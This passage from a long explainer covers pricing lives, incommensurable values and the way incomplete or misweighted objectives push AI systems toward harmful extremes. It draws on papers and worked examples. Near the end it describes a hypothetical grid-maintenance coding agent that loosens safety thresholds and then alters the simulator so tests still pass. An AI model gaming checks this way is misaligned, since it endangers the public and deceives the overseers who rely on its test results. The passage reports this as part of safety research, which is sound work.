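Another part of the same government still prices these pollutants. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, recommends money values for fine particles, nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides. But in May 2025 the department removed its value for carbon dioxide, citing an executive order. That value had been $250 for a metric ton emitted in 2026.

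### Whether refusing a price undervalues lives

Many people would rather not put a price on lives. In their textbook, Poole and Mackworth argue that this does harm, using the example of earthquake-proofing public schools. Decision-makers are reluctant to trade money against children's lives, but according to the textbook, they tend to undervalue those lives when they avoid an explicit trade-off.

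In an example with invented figures, a severe earthquake strikes a town once every 500 years on average. Pupils are in school for 13% of the hours in a year. If the earthquake comes while they are there, the building has a 20% chance of collapsing, which would kill 100 of them. Over the next 50 years, the chance of such a disaster is about 1 in 385, and the expected number of deaths is 0.26. If preventing one death is worth $14.2m, preventing these expected deaths is worth $3.7m.

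A school board that thinks only of "1 in 385" may choose a new roof over a $1m reinforcement that would remove the risk. Though none of its members would say so aloud, the board would then be acting as if a child's life were worth less than $3.8m, about a quarter of the official figure.

The $3.7m depends on treating a death in forty years as equal to a death now. The US Department of Transportation tells grant applicants to discount all benefits by 7% a year. Doing that here would cut the sum to about $1.0m and make the reinforcement borderline. An explicit calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that the board will protect the children, but it shows which assumption the decision depends on.

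Evidence from actual programmes suggests that implied prices can be too high or too low. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected American estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxic substances. At $2.8m a year, saving someone with forty years left to live would cost $112m, so controls at that price overvalue lives compared with the official figures.

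In 1996 Tengs and John Graham examined 185 of these measures and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the costly environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so there was no spending to redirect. Her objection weakens the estimate of 60,000 lives more than the finding that costs vary enormously. But the data don't distinguish agencies that set explicit prices from those that refused to, so they can't show that refusal caused the variation.

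Explicit prices also vary. For treatments for ultra-rare diseases, NICE applies a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the standard one, because they are hard to develop and test on so few patients. The British road-safety value comes to about £60,000 per year of life for someone with forty years left, roughly double what NICE normally accepts for a year of full health. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Tengs and colleagues found, and anyone who disagrees can look up the figures and ask for a reason. Parents at the school can do the same only if the board writes its price down.

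## Factors that resist a common scale

So far the parcel company has put money, injuries and noise on one scale, and its only difficulty was finding the right numbers. Some philosophers think that no right numbers exist for certain values. They call these values incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. The word has other uses, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that it covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

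*The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin and applies the claim to AI. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, no set of weights for them is correct. A utility function can only weigh them arbitrarily, switch between orderings, or leave some out. Written principles don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to apply them when they conflict.

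The paper adds that every weighting sacrifices something that matters, but this alone is weak evidence that the factors lack a common scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. They can clearly prefer the vanilla and still feel that nothing replaces the lost chocolate. Philosophers therefore usually rely on a different argument for incommensurability.

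### The small-improvement argument

In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument has four steps:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than one would also be better than the other.

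The completeness axiom rules this out, because it requires one of any two options to be at least as good as the other.

The parcel company can run the same test. Suppose its managers can't choose between plans B and C, and an analyst then makes plan B $1,000 cheaper. If the two plans had been tied, the managers should now choose B. If they still can't choose, no single price for an injury describes what they think.

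Factors that differ in kind may make some pairs of options impossible to rank, but not others. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a shopper who prefers three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges, but who may be unable to rank the first bundle against one apple and seven oranges.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. On the ignorance reading, one career is better and the person can't tell which. Wang replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, and who would have found the choice hard even if he had known exactly what each option would achieve. A defender of the ignorance reading can answer that he would still not have known how much those facts mattered.

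Others attribute the apparent failure of comparison to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better" may have borderline cases too. It would then be neither true nor false that the improved legal career is better than the musical one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the four steps can't distinguish vagueness from a real failure of comparison. The vagueness explanation is also more economical, since people already accept that words can be vague.

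A third group accepts the argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable, with no relation of value between them. Derek Parfit and Ruth Chang each proposed a milder conclusion. Parfit thought that two poets and a novelist competing for a prize might be only roughly equal, so that a slightly better poet need not beat the novelist. Chang says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. If one small drop in creativity can't make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This argument may prove too much, because it resembles the old puzzle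 in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap.

A designer doesn't have to settle this debate, but each reading suggests a different remedy. If the managers don't know enough to compare two plans, they have a reason to pay for more research. If the comparison is vague, they have a reason to set a cutoff and apply it consistently. If the plans are on a par, they can commit to either without making a mistake.

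### Whether acting reveals a ranking

One could object that the company has to run some plan next year, and that running plan C would show it ranks C above B, even if its managers say they are torn.

But choosing an option is different from judging it better. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between choosing an option that is at least as good as every other and choosing one that is not worse than any other. By the second standard, the company can justify either plan without ranking them. Wang describes three people who choose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. One prefers Lisbon, another picks it arbitrarily, and the third is torn at first but comes to prefer it after more thought. A program that has only their booking records can't distinguish these cases.

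Incomparable options cause errors when a program learns weights from choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that the program will treat a person who must choose between such options as irrational, because they may choose differently the next time. The usual choice formula treats an even split as equal utility, so the program would record a tie and then favour whichever option came with an extra $1,000. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) traces such indecision to a person's having several priorities that favour different options. A designer can let people answer "I can't say" and then offer a slightly improved version of one option. Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurability from a tie if asked directly, but this follow-up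 question doesn't require them to.

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices language models make when forced to choose. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such choices stay consistent when an option changes slightly. They wrote a series of seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning switched on, did so throughout 74.3% of the series, while the larger GPT-5.4, without reasoning, did so in 41.3%. The test is strict, since a series fails if the model chooses a better version even slightly less often than a worse one. Even so, a utility function that fits a set of forced choices may not predict what the model will choose when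 one option improves slightly.

A harder objection is that someone who may choose either of two unranked options can end up worse off after a series of such choices. Our musician could switch to a legal career slightly worse than the one turned down, then to a musical career slightly worse than the original, and finally pay to get the original back. The philosopher John Broome answers that whoever chose music over law also turned down every worse legal career. A program can apply this answer by recording the options it has rejected and refusing anything worse than one of them.

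### What a utility function leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that utility functions leave out unranked pairs of options, among other things. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two without finding them equal. A utility function can't represent this because it must assign each option a number, which makes the two either equal or ranked.

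A utility also does not show why one option is better. Two managers might both choose plan C, one to protect the drivers and the other to avoid lawsuits. The same utilities could describe both managers until a new plan reduces injuries but makes lawsuits more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a human decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options separately by each value, combines those evaluations where willing, and then decides. They also describe representations that allow for gaps in a person's preferences, such as a list of scores for each option or a range of utilities instead of a single number.

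They concede that a utility function is useful because it is compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. An approximate utility function may do no harm in routine choices where people readily trade one factor for another.

### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concluding that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions at all. He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles in this field contradict one another.

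The simplest of these proofs uses four principles. Suppose a million people have excellent lives, at welfare level 100, and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise all of them to 101 and add a crowd of new people at level 1. This makes things no worse, because everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. Now put everyone at level 2. If the crowd is large enough, this equal outcome is at least as good as the unequal one.
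3. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better, because everybody gains.
4. But the original million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the huge population at level 3 is better than the original million, and the fourth implies that it is not. A utility function assigns every population a number, so it has to violate at least one of the principles.

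Learning the utility function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley also rejects a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare, because a technology that allowed a far larger population could make the average irrelevant. Some philosophers accept that a vast population with barely good lives can be the best outcome, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a system while people disagree so deeply about it.

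He proposes leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the four comparisons must be left undecided, because any three determine the fourth. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violating each of the four principles add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

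The mathematics is sound, but Eckersley's conclusion needs further assumptions. Anyone who confidently rejects one of the principles can have a utility function without contradiction. Leaving pairs unranked avoids ruling against some of the principles, but it doesn't satisfy all four. The system also still has to decide what to do. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he admits that none is ideal.

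The proof also concerns choices that affect how many people exist. A dispatch program rarely makes such choices, though Eckersley argues that a system allocating medical resources does. He expects similar contradictions between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, but doesn't prove this in general. His case about powerful AI depends on two further conjectures, which he doesn't prove: that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. The theorem therefore gives a reason for caution about ranking populations, but much weaker support for banning utility functions elsewhere.

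### Limits, priorities, separate scores and people

A designer who can't defend one set of weights has several alternatives. For the three delivery plans, they give these results:

| Rule | Plans that remain |
|---|---|
| At most two serious injuries a year, then lowest cost | B |
| At most one serious injury a year, then lowest cost | C |
| Fewest injuries first, with cost only to break ties | C |
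| Separate scores, dropping only plans that are worse overall at any weights | A, B and C |
| Any injury price from $300,000 to $600,000, with noise at $80 a home | B and C |

The first two rules are hard limits, which every permitted plan must meet no matter what the company would gain by breaking them. A hard limit is easy to state and check, but it can rule out every plan. If the company allowed no expected injuries, none of the three plans would qualify, so the program needs a fallback, such as choosing the plan that comes closest. The limit here also applies only to the average number of injuries per year. If injuries happen independently, about 26% of years under plan C would still have two or more.

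Under strict priority, the program compares injuries first and considers cost only if the injuries are equal. Benavoli and colleagues represent this with a list of utilities in order of rank, compared one at a time like the letters of words in a dictionary. No amount of a lower-ranked factor can make up for any loss in a higher one. Even a $50m plan would beat plan C if it had 0.99 expected injuries. Estimates of injuries almost never match exactly, so in practice the program would ignore cost. Strict priority works better when ties are common, as with the kidney exchange algorithm that used the public's preferences only to break ties.

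Keeping separate scores avoids both problems. The program removes a plan only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It would remove Plan D, which has the same injuries and noise as Plan C but a higher cost. Wang describes a study of liver allocation in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies, removed the inferior ones in this way, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

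The method can leave a long list that includes absurd plans. A plan that cost $1 less than A and injured forty people a year would stay on the list, because no other plan is as cheap. Wang makes the general point that the method can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie or an obvious preference.

To separate these cases, Wang suggests giving a program several sets of acceptable weights and treating a choice as hard only when the sets lead to different choices. Suppose the managers think any injury price between $300,000 and $600,000 is defensible. Plan A loses throughout that range, while B is best below $420,000 and C is best above it. Making B $1,000 cheaper moves the boundary to $421,000, so the choice is still hard, as in the small-improvement argument. B would have to be more than $180,000 cheaper to win at every price in the range. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it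 in a working system, and someone still has to choose the range.

A person can choose among the remaining plans. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Ruth Chang's criticism that most AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she argues that designers should teach models to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who then commit to an option. She thinks the commitment itself gives them a new reason to stay with their choice.

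The company could easily do this for a yearly plan, but a self-driving car can't return control to its passenger at every difficult moment. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could call a person, or shut down if nobody answers. But if the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act immediately and report what it did for later review.

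A language model may be a poor substitute for that person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that in several contested cases, most models systematically favoured the patient whom most people did not favour. For example, people were willing to trade off a patient's criminal record against having dependent children, but the models often did not.

### Whether one reward is enough

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is normally a single number. "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver and three co-authors, argues that maximising such a reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead a program to learn about tides, tools and persuading people to help. The paper also argues that one number can represent a weighted combination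 of objectives, so methods for several objectives are only special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, a list with one entry. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can explain a decision by describing the trade-off it made. They think several rewards are easier to specify than one number that captures everything. They find the pebble example alarming because an agent rewarded only for pebbles has no incentive to spare anything else.

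They also object that adding up weighted scores can exclude good compromises. Suppose three routes give two districts these scores for quiet:

| Route | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

No other route beats route 3 on both scores, and a company that cares most about the worse-off district would choose it. But if the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is always 4 for route 3 and at least 5 for either route 1 or route 2, so route 3 never ranks first. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would rank route 3 first and still produce a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against every utility function.

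A single reward can represent some goals but not others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which it can. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including completeness, plus a condition on how they treat delay. The reward must also depend only on the agent's latest experience, and the total may discount later rewards.

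Hard limits can break these conditions. Suppose the company caps expected injuries at one a year, and a new plan E would cause half an injury a year and cost $3.5m. The company ranks C first because it is the cheapest plan within the cap, then E, then B, which exceeds the cap. Continuity requires some lottery between C and B to be exactly as good as E. But any chance of B raises expected injuries above the cap, so no such lottery exists.

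*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markovian reward can combine several rewards only as a fixed weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't express strict priority, a threshold, or concern for whichever reward is lowest. It also usually can't express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.

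These proofs use a strict definition of expressing a task: the reward must correctly rank every way of behaving. If the designer only needs the best behaviour to rank first, a suitable reward exists for any fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because learning programs rarely find the best behaviour, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. When there are only a few options, a large weight may be enough. With only plans A, B and C, any injury price above $420,000 gives the same answer as strict priority.

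Giving an agent several rewards doesn't remove the need to choose between objectives. Vamplew and colleagues still give their agent a rule for making that choice, and they want people to review and adjust the rule regularly. The practical advantage is that a reviewer can see from the separate scores what the agent gave up.

### The price that a limit sets

A hard limit on injuries implies a price for preventing them, even though a company might adopt the limit to avoid setting one. A cap of one serious injury a year forces the company to choose plan C. Compared with plan B, plan C costs $0.5m more, prevents one injury and spares 1,000 homes from noise at night. At $80 a home, the quieter nights are worth $80,000, so the company is paying $420,000 to prevent the injury. This is more than the managers' original $333,000 and about a third of the official American value.

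The price of preventing an injury depends on the plans available. If plan C cost $5m more than B, the same cap would require the company to pay almost $5m to prevent one injury. Once a plan meets the cap, the program places no value on further safety, so it would reject a plan with 0.1 expected injuries if it cost $1 more than C. The company can correct this by also giving weight to injuries below the cap.

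People who believe in rights can accept that a limit on injuries implies a dollar value and still deny that this value explains the limit. An inspector who refuses a $10,000 bribe gives up $10,000, but it doesn't follow that the inspector would have accepted $10,001. Similarly, a company may limit injuries because it owes its drivers a safe job, whatever dollar value an economist calculates from the limit.

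The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who defend refusing to compare some goods. Raz argues that companionship is open only to people who believe that it can't be measured against money. In his view, someone who would weigh an offer of money for leaving a spouse for a month has chosen a kind of life without companionship, but isn't acting against reason. Elizabeth Anderson discusses a person who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks the person should consider what they owe to each, without comparing the overall value of mother and friend. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods.

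A cap of one injury a year expresses the duty less clearly, because it accepts that a driver will probably get hurt. A duty never to risk an injury would keep every van in the depot. A rule that no van leaves with faulty brakes fits better, because the company can obey it every day and each driver can demand it. The managers should still work out what the rule costs, since money spent on brakes can't also pay for safer loading equipment. They can budget with that figure without treating it as a price at which they would send out a van with faulty brakes.

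## What happens to a factor that is left out

The parcel company's managers have priced a serious injury at $333,000 and a year of disturbed nights at $80 a home. If the programmer enters the first price but forgets the second, the program still ranks the three plans as it would with noise included, with plan B first, plan C second and plan A last.

Then a planner adds a fourth option, which replaces the consultant's overpriced plan as plan D. Under this plan, the vans drive all night through residential streets. The roads are empty, so fewer vans can do the work and they have fewer collisions. The plan costs $1.7m and has one expected serious injury, but it disturbs 20,000 homes.

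| Plan | Cost | Injuries at $333,000 | Total without noise | Homes at $80 | Total with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00m | $1.33m | $3.33m | $0.24m | $3.57m |
| B | $2.30m | $0.67m | $2.97m | $0.12m | $3.09m |
| C | $2.80m | $0.33m | $3.13m | $0.04m | $3.17m |
| D | $1.70m | $0.33m | $2.03m | $1.60m | $3.63m |

Plan D is the best of the four by a wide margin if noise is left out, but the worst if it is counted. The program, which ignores noise, chooses D and reports a saving of about $930,000 over plan B, but by the managers' own prices the company and its neighbours are about $550,000 worse off.

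The more plans the program considers, the more likely it is to find one that has a low total only because it harms something left out of the count. Suppose one in every thousand possible plans is cheap and safe only because it keeps residents awake. A planner who sketches three plans at random has a 0.3% chance of including one. A program that generates 1,000 plans has a 63% chance, and one that generates 10,000 is almost certain to include one. The program then picks the plan with the lowest total rather than a random one, and a plan that harms something uncounted tends to have a low total. Better search software can therefore make the same omission more harmful.

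### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, people care about several factors and want more of each. A harm such as noise enters with its sign reversed, as quiet. Raising any factor uses more of a shared, limited resource, so the factors can't all be high at once. Each factor has a minimum level. The designer gives the system an objective that rises with some of the factors and leaves out at least one. The system then changes the world gradually, by any route within the resource limit, until the objective is as high as it can get.

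By Theorem 1, if this process settles down, every omitted factor ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the system has settled while an omitted factor, say quiet, is still slightly above its floor. Reducing quiet a little leaves the objective unchanged and frees some of the resource. The system can then raise the objective by using that resource on a factor the objective includes. So the objective was not yet at its highest point, and the system had not settled.

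A program that doesn't count noise treats quiet streets as unused road capacity, so it can route traffic through them without any hostility towards the residents.

The final state described by the theorem is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four scores. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squared scores at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, and engagement quality can be measured with some effort. The designers include only those two in the objective.

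Suppose that no score can fall below zero and that the service starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 (these figures are invented). The system then raises revenue and quality together:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

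At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of that gain, so the trade is a good one. Once revenue scores 7 and diversity scores 1, the same gain reduces diversity by seven times its size. The last step raises the objective by 1% and eliminates what was left of diversity and well-being.

A team that checked its results early would see the objective and true utility rising together, and could reasonably conclude that the objective was working. The curve also appears outside toy examples. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites 2023 experiments in which Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they used reinforcement learning with a simplified model of the reward.

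In this example, listing more factors gives a better result even if the list is incomplete. If the objective is the sum of the listed factors, true utility ends at 10 with one factor, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. A service that started at 16 and listed three factors would therefore increase true utility despite omitting the fourth.

### How bad it can get

The recommendation service loses only about two points overall, because nothing falls below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit.

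Pursuing an incomplete objective will eventually reduce utility to any given level or lower, if any one of the factors it omits can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete objective and every omitted factor exactly when utility and the resource limit satisfy a condition called compactness. Roughly, any change to the world, if it goes far enough in one direction, must become either impossible or worse than the given level. Diminishing returns, where each factor adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, are one common way to meet this condition.

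The proof resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest objective value. If the omitted factor can fall further from that state, the system can lower it and use the freed resource to raise the objective. The resulting state must be worse than the chosen level, because its objective value is higher than that of any state at least as good as that level.

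An example from Neth shows how much depends on the floor. People care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, but the objective includes only happiness. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The squares in the previous example would not work here, because a score of −3 would use as much attention as a score of 3. Neth puts the floor at zero, and the other two rows apply the same formula to lower floors.

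| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

Between the first row and the last, happiness rises by 0.07 and beauty falls by 100. The loss is unlimited only if beauty can fall without limit, because utility has a minimum when every factor has one. Night noise has a worst level because the company can disturb only so many homes on so many nights. The harm from leaving noise out is therefore limited, though it may still be large.

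Compactness also fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose happiness and beauty can add up to at most 5, people value beauty twice as much as happiness, and the objective mentions only beauty. Leaving out happiness then does no harm, because each unit of happiness the system gives up always yields one unit of beauty, which people value more.

### A test for an omitted factor

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when optimisation does harm. It is too weak in one respect, because it can hold even when the system improves things. In an example where compactness holds, utility rises from 4 to 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 2, but falls from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3.

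The condition is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Someone who thinks things can only get so bad might compress the same utilities onto a scale from 0 to 1. The system would still end up in the same corner, and people would still rank that corner below the start, but the condition would no longer hold.

Neth offers a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted factor is above its floor today and every possible state with that factor at its floor is worse than today's. Full optimisation will push the factor to its floor (Theorem 1), so it must leave people worse off than when they started.

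A designer can put this to the managers by asking whether any gain in the factors already counted could make up for the omitted one falling as low as it can go. Suppose the company now runs plan B, and the 20,000 homes are all the homes on its routes. Disturbing every one would add $1.48m of harm. To make up for that, a plan would have to cut the combined cost of money and injuries from $2.97m to below $1.49m, and even plan D reduces it only to $2.03m. Unless someone can find a far cheaper plan, noise meets the condition and belongs in the objective.

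Neth also compares the loss from using an incomplete objective with the cost of finding and using the true one. With the four plans in the table, leaving out noise costs about $550,000 a year, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much to measure noise and include it.

Both theorems describe where the process ends, not how quickly the system gets there, and a weak program might never come close. They also assume a system that maximises its objective. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, discussed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited. He thought it neatly formalised the idea that a forgotten factor usually ends up at an extreme value, but in the comments he doubted that a utility maximiser is a good model of AI systems in general. The model fits a dispatch program that sorts plans by their total, but it fits a language model told to maximise profit less well, because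 the language model has at least been trained on text about the other things people care about.

### Objectives that include every factor

The model covers only objectives that drop a factor altogether, which Neth calls subset proxies. People also use objectives that include all the right factors in too simple a formula, for example with equal weights because nobody knows the true ones. Or they use something that merely correlates with what they want, as the hospital software did with health spending. (Theorem 1 still applies in the second case, because its proof requires only that the objective rise with the factors it mentions.)

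Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that rise with every factor people care about but may trade those factors off at the wrong rates. Assuming that no factor can rise or fall forever, they prove that some objective of this kind will drive utility down to a given level if and only if a state on the frontier is at least that bad. The frontier is the set of states in which no factor can improve unless another gets worse. A designer can estimate how much damage wrong trade-offs could do by looking for the worst state in this set.

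In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers, but the agent can then afford fewer meals. An objective that increases with both factors can still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

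With invented figures and a budget of $1,000 a day, the agent might have these options:

| Ingredients per meal | Meals | Satisfaction (0 to 10) | Score if a point is worth 50 meals | Score if a point is worth 35 meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| $4 | 250 | 6 | 550 | 460 |
| $5 | 200 | 8 | 600 | 480 |
| $10 | 100 | 9 | 550 | 415 |

The owner thinks a point of satisfaction is worth 50 meals, so would choose the $5 ingredients. An agent that values a point at 35 meals, only 30% less, serves 500 meals that nobody enjoys. The choice jumps from the third row to the first when the weight drops below 37.5, rather than shifting gradually towards cheaper food.

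The dispatch program can make the same jump, because plan D beats plan B whenever noise is priced below about $50 a home. If a programmer priced noise at $40, residents would lose as much sleep as if the programmer had left it out.

Including every factor gives some protection. The restaurant agent would never buy the best ingredients and throw half of them away, because it could then improve one factor without worsening the other. Cross and colleagues show that an objective of this kind can lead to the worst possible state only if no other state is better all round or worse all round. They call this "possible, but not terribly natural".

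### What a proof of existence shows

Theorem 2 applies to every objective that omits a factor, as long as its conditions hold. Cross and colleagues instead prove that at least one of the objectives that meet some standard is disastrous. They don't say how likely a designer is to end up with a disastrous one.

In another of their examples, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People rate the three safe settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent gives the safe settings the same ratings but rates the crash at 1. It would pass a test that allowed it to be wrong about a quarter of the settings, and it would then choose the crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and the agent could be right about all but one and still choose a crash.

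They also prove that in a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough if it permits any error. The proof adds a very thin spike to people's true utility function at the worst state. A test that samples states at random will almost always miss the spike, but a powerful optimiser will eventually find it.

An objective that agrees with people in nearly every case may therefore still be unsafe to maximise. Agreement matters most in the states the system will rank highest, and average agreement over typical states is weak evidence of agreement there. In the railway example, anyone who looked at the setting the agent ranked highest would spot the crash at once.

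But the proofs give no reason to expect a disaster from any particular objective. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function isn't especially natural, and that they expect most natural objectives to do well if the test is strict. Estimating the danger would require knowing which objectives a training process tends to produce. Simpler objectives may be more common, but the probabilities depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

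Likely errors are easier to judge in weights set by hand. The managers' $80 came from a rough exercise in which their price for an injury was about a quarter of the official American value. An error of 40% would bring the noise price below $50, so the company should take the possibility of choosing plan D seriously. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for an objective that a neural network has learned from millions of human judgements.

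### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how well a very capable system does on average across many possible worlds and many things people might want, aiming to show more than that a bad objective exists.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an objective unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call the average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two. To stay above the threshold, they prove, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

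(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here V is the threshold, and v is the average result of pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable system could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes get rarer. A good outcome may also be out of reach in the actual world, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/p alternatives.

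The paper's conclusion that the information needed is prohibitive depends on the figures. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which would fit in an email. The paper suggests far larger numbers: specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

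The theorem also assumes that the system can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is. Real preferences allow such inferences. Anyone who learns that residents hate having 20,000 homes disturbed can guess how they would feel about 19,000. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version in which the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. It argues that the requirement could stay just as large, using a special case in which all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If only some of them are attainable in any given world, reaching any outcome in the group is easier than reaching a particular one, and the requirement shrinks.

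The paper is more persuasive about why capability matters. It imagines a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not have got such changes accepted. The authors note that people can usually fix any one failure of this kind once they have found it, and that most recorded cases have been harmless. Their worry is that a capable agent has too many such options for anyone to list in advance. (They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can make an imperfect objective useful.)

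### Incomplete contracts, side effects and Goodhart's law

Economists faced a similar problem long before computer scientists did. A contract can't specify what each party must do in every situation, because drafting takes time, some terms are too costly to enforce, and some information arrives only later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares such contracts to rewards for AI systems, which engineers can't specify completely either. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and reply. People who sign an incomplete contract can plan to renegotiate it or leave a court to fill the gaps, but a dispatch program has no such arrangement unless someone builds one.

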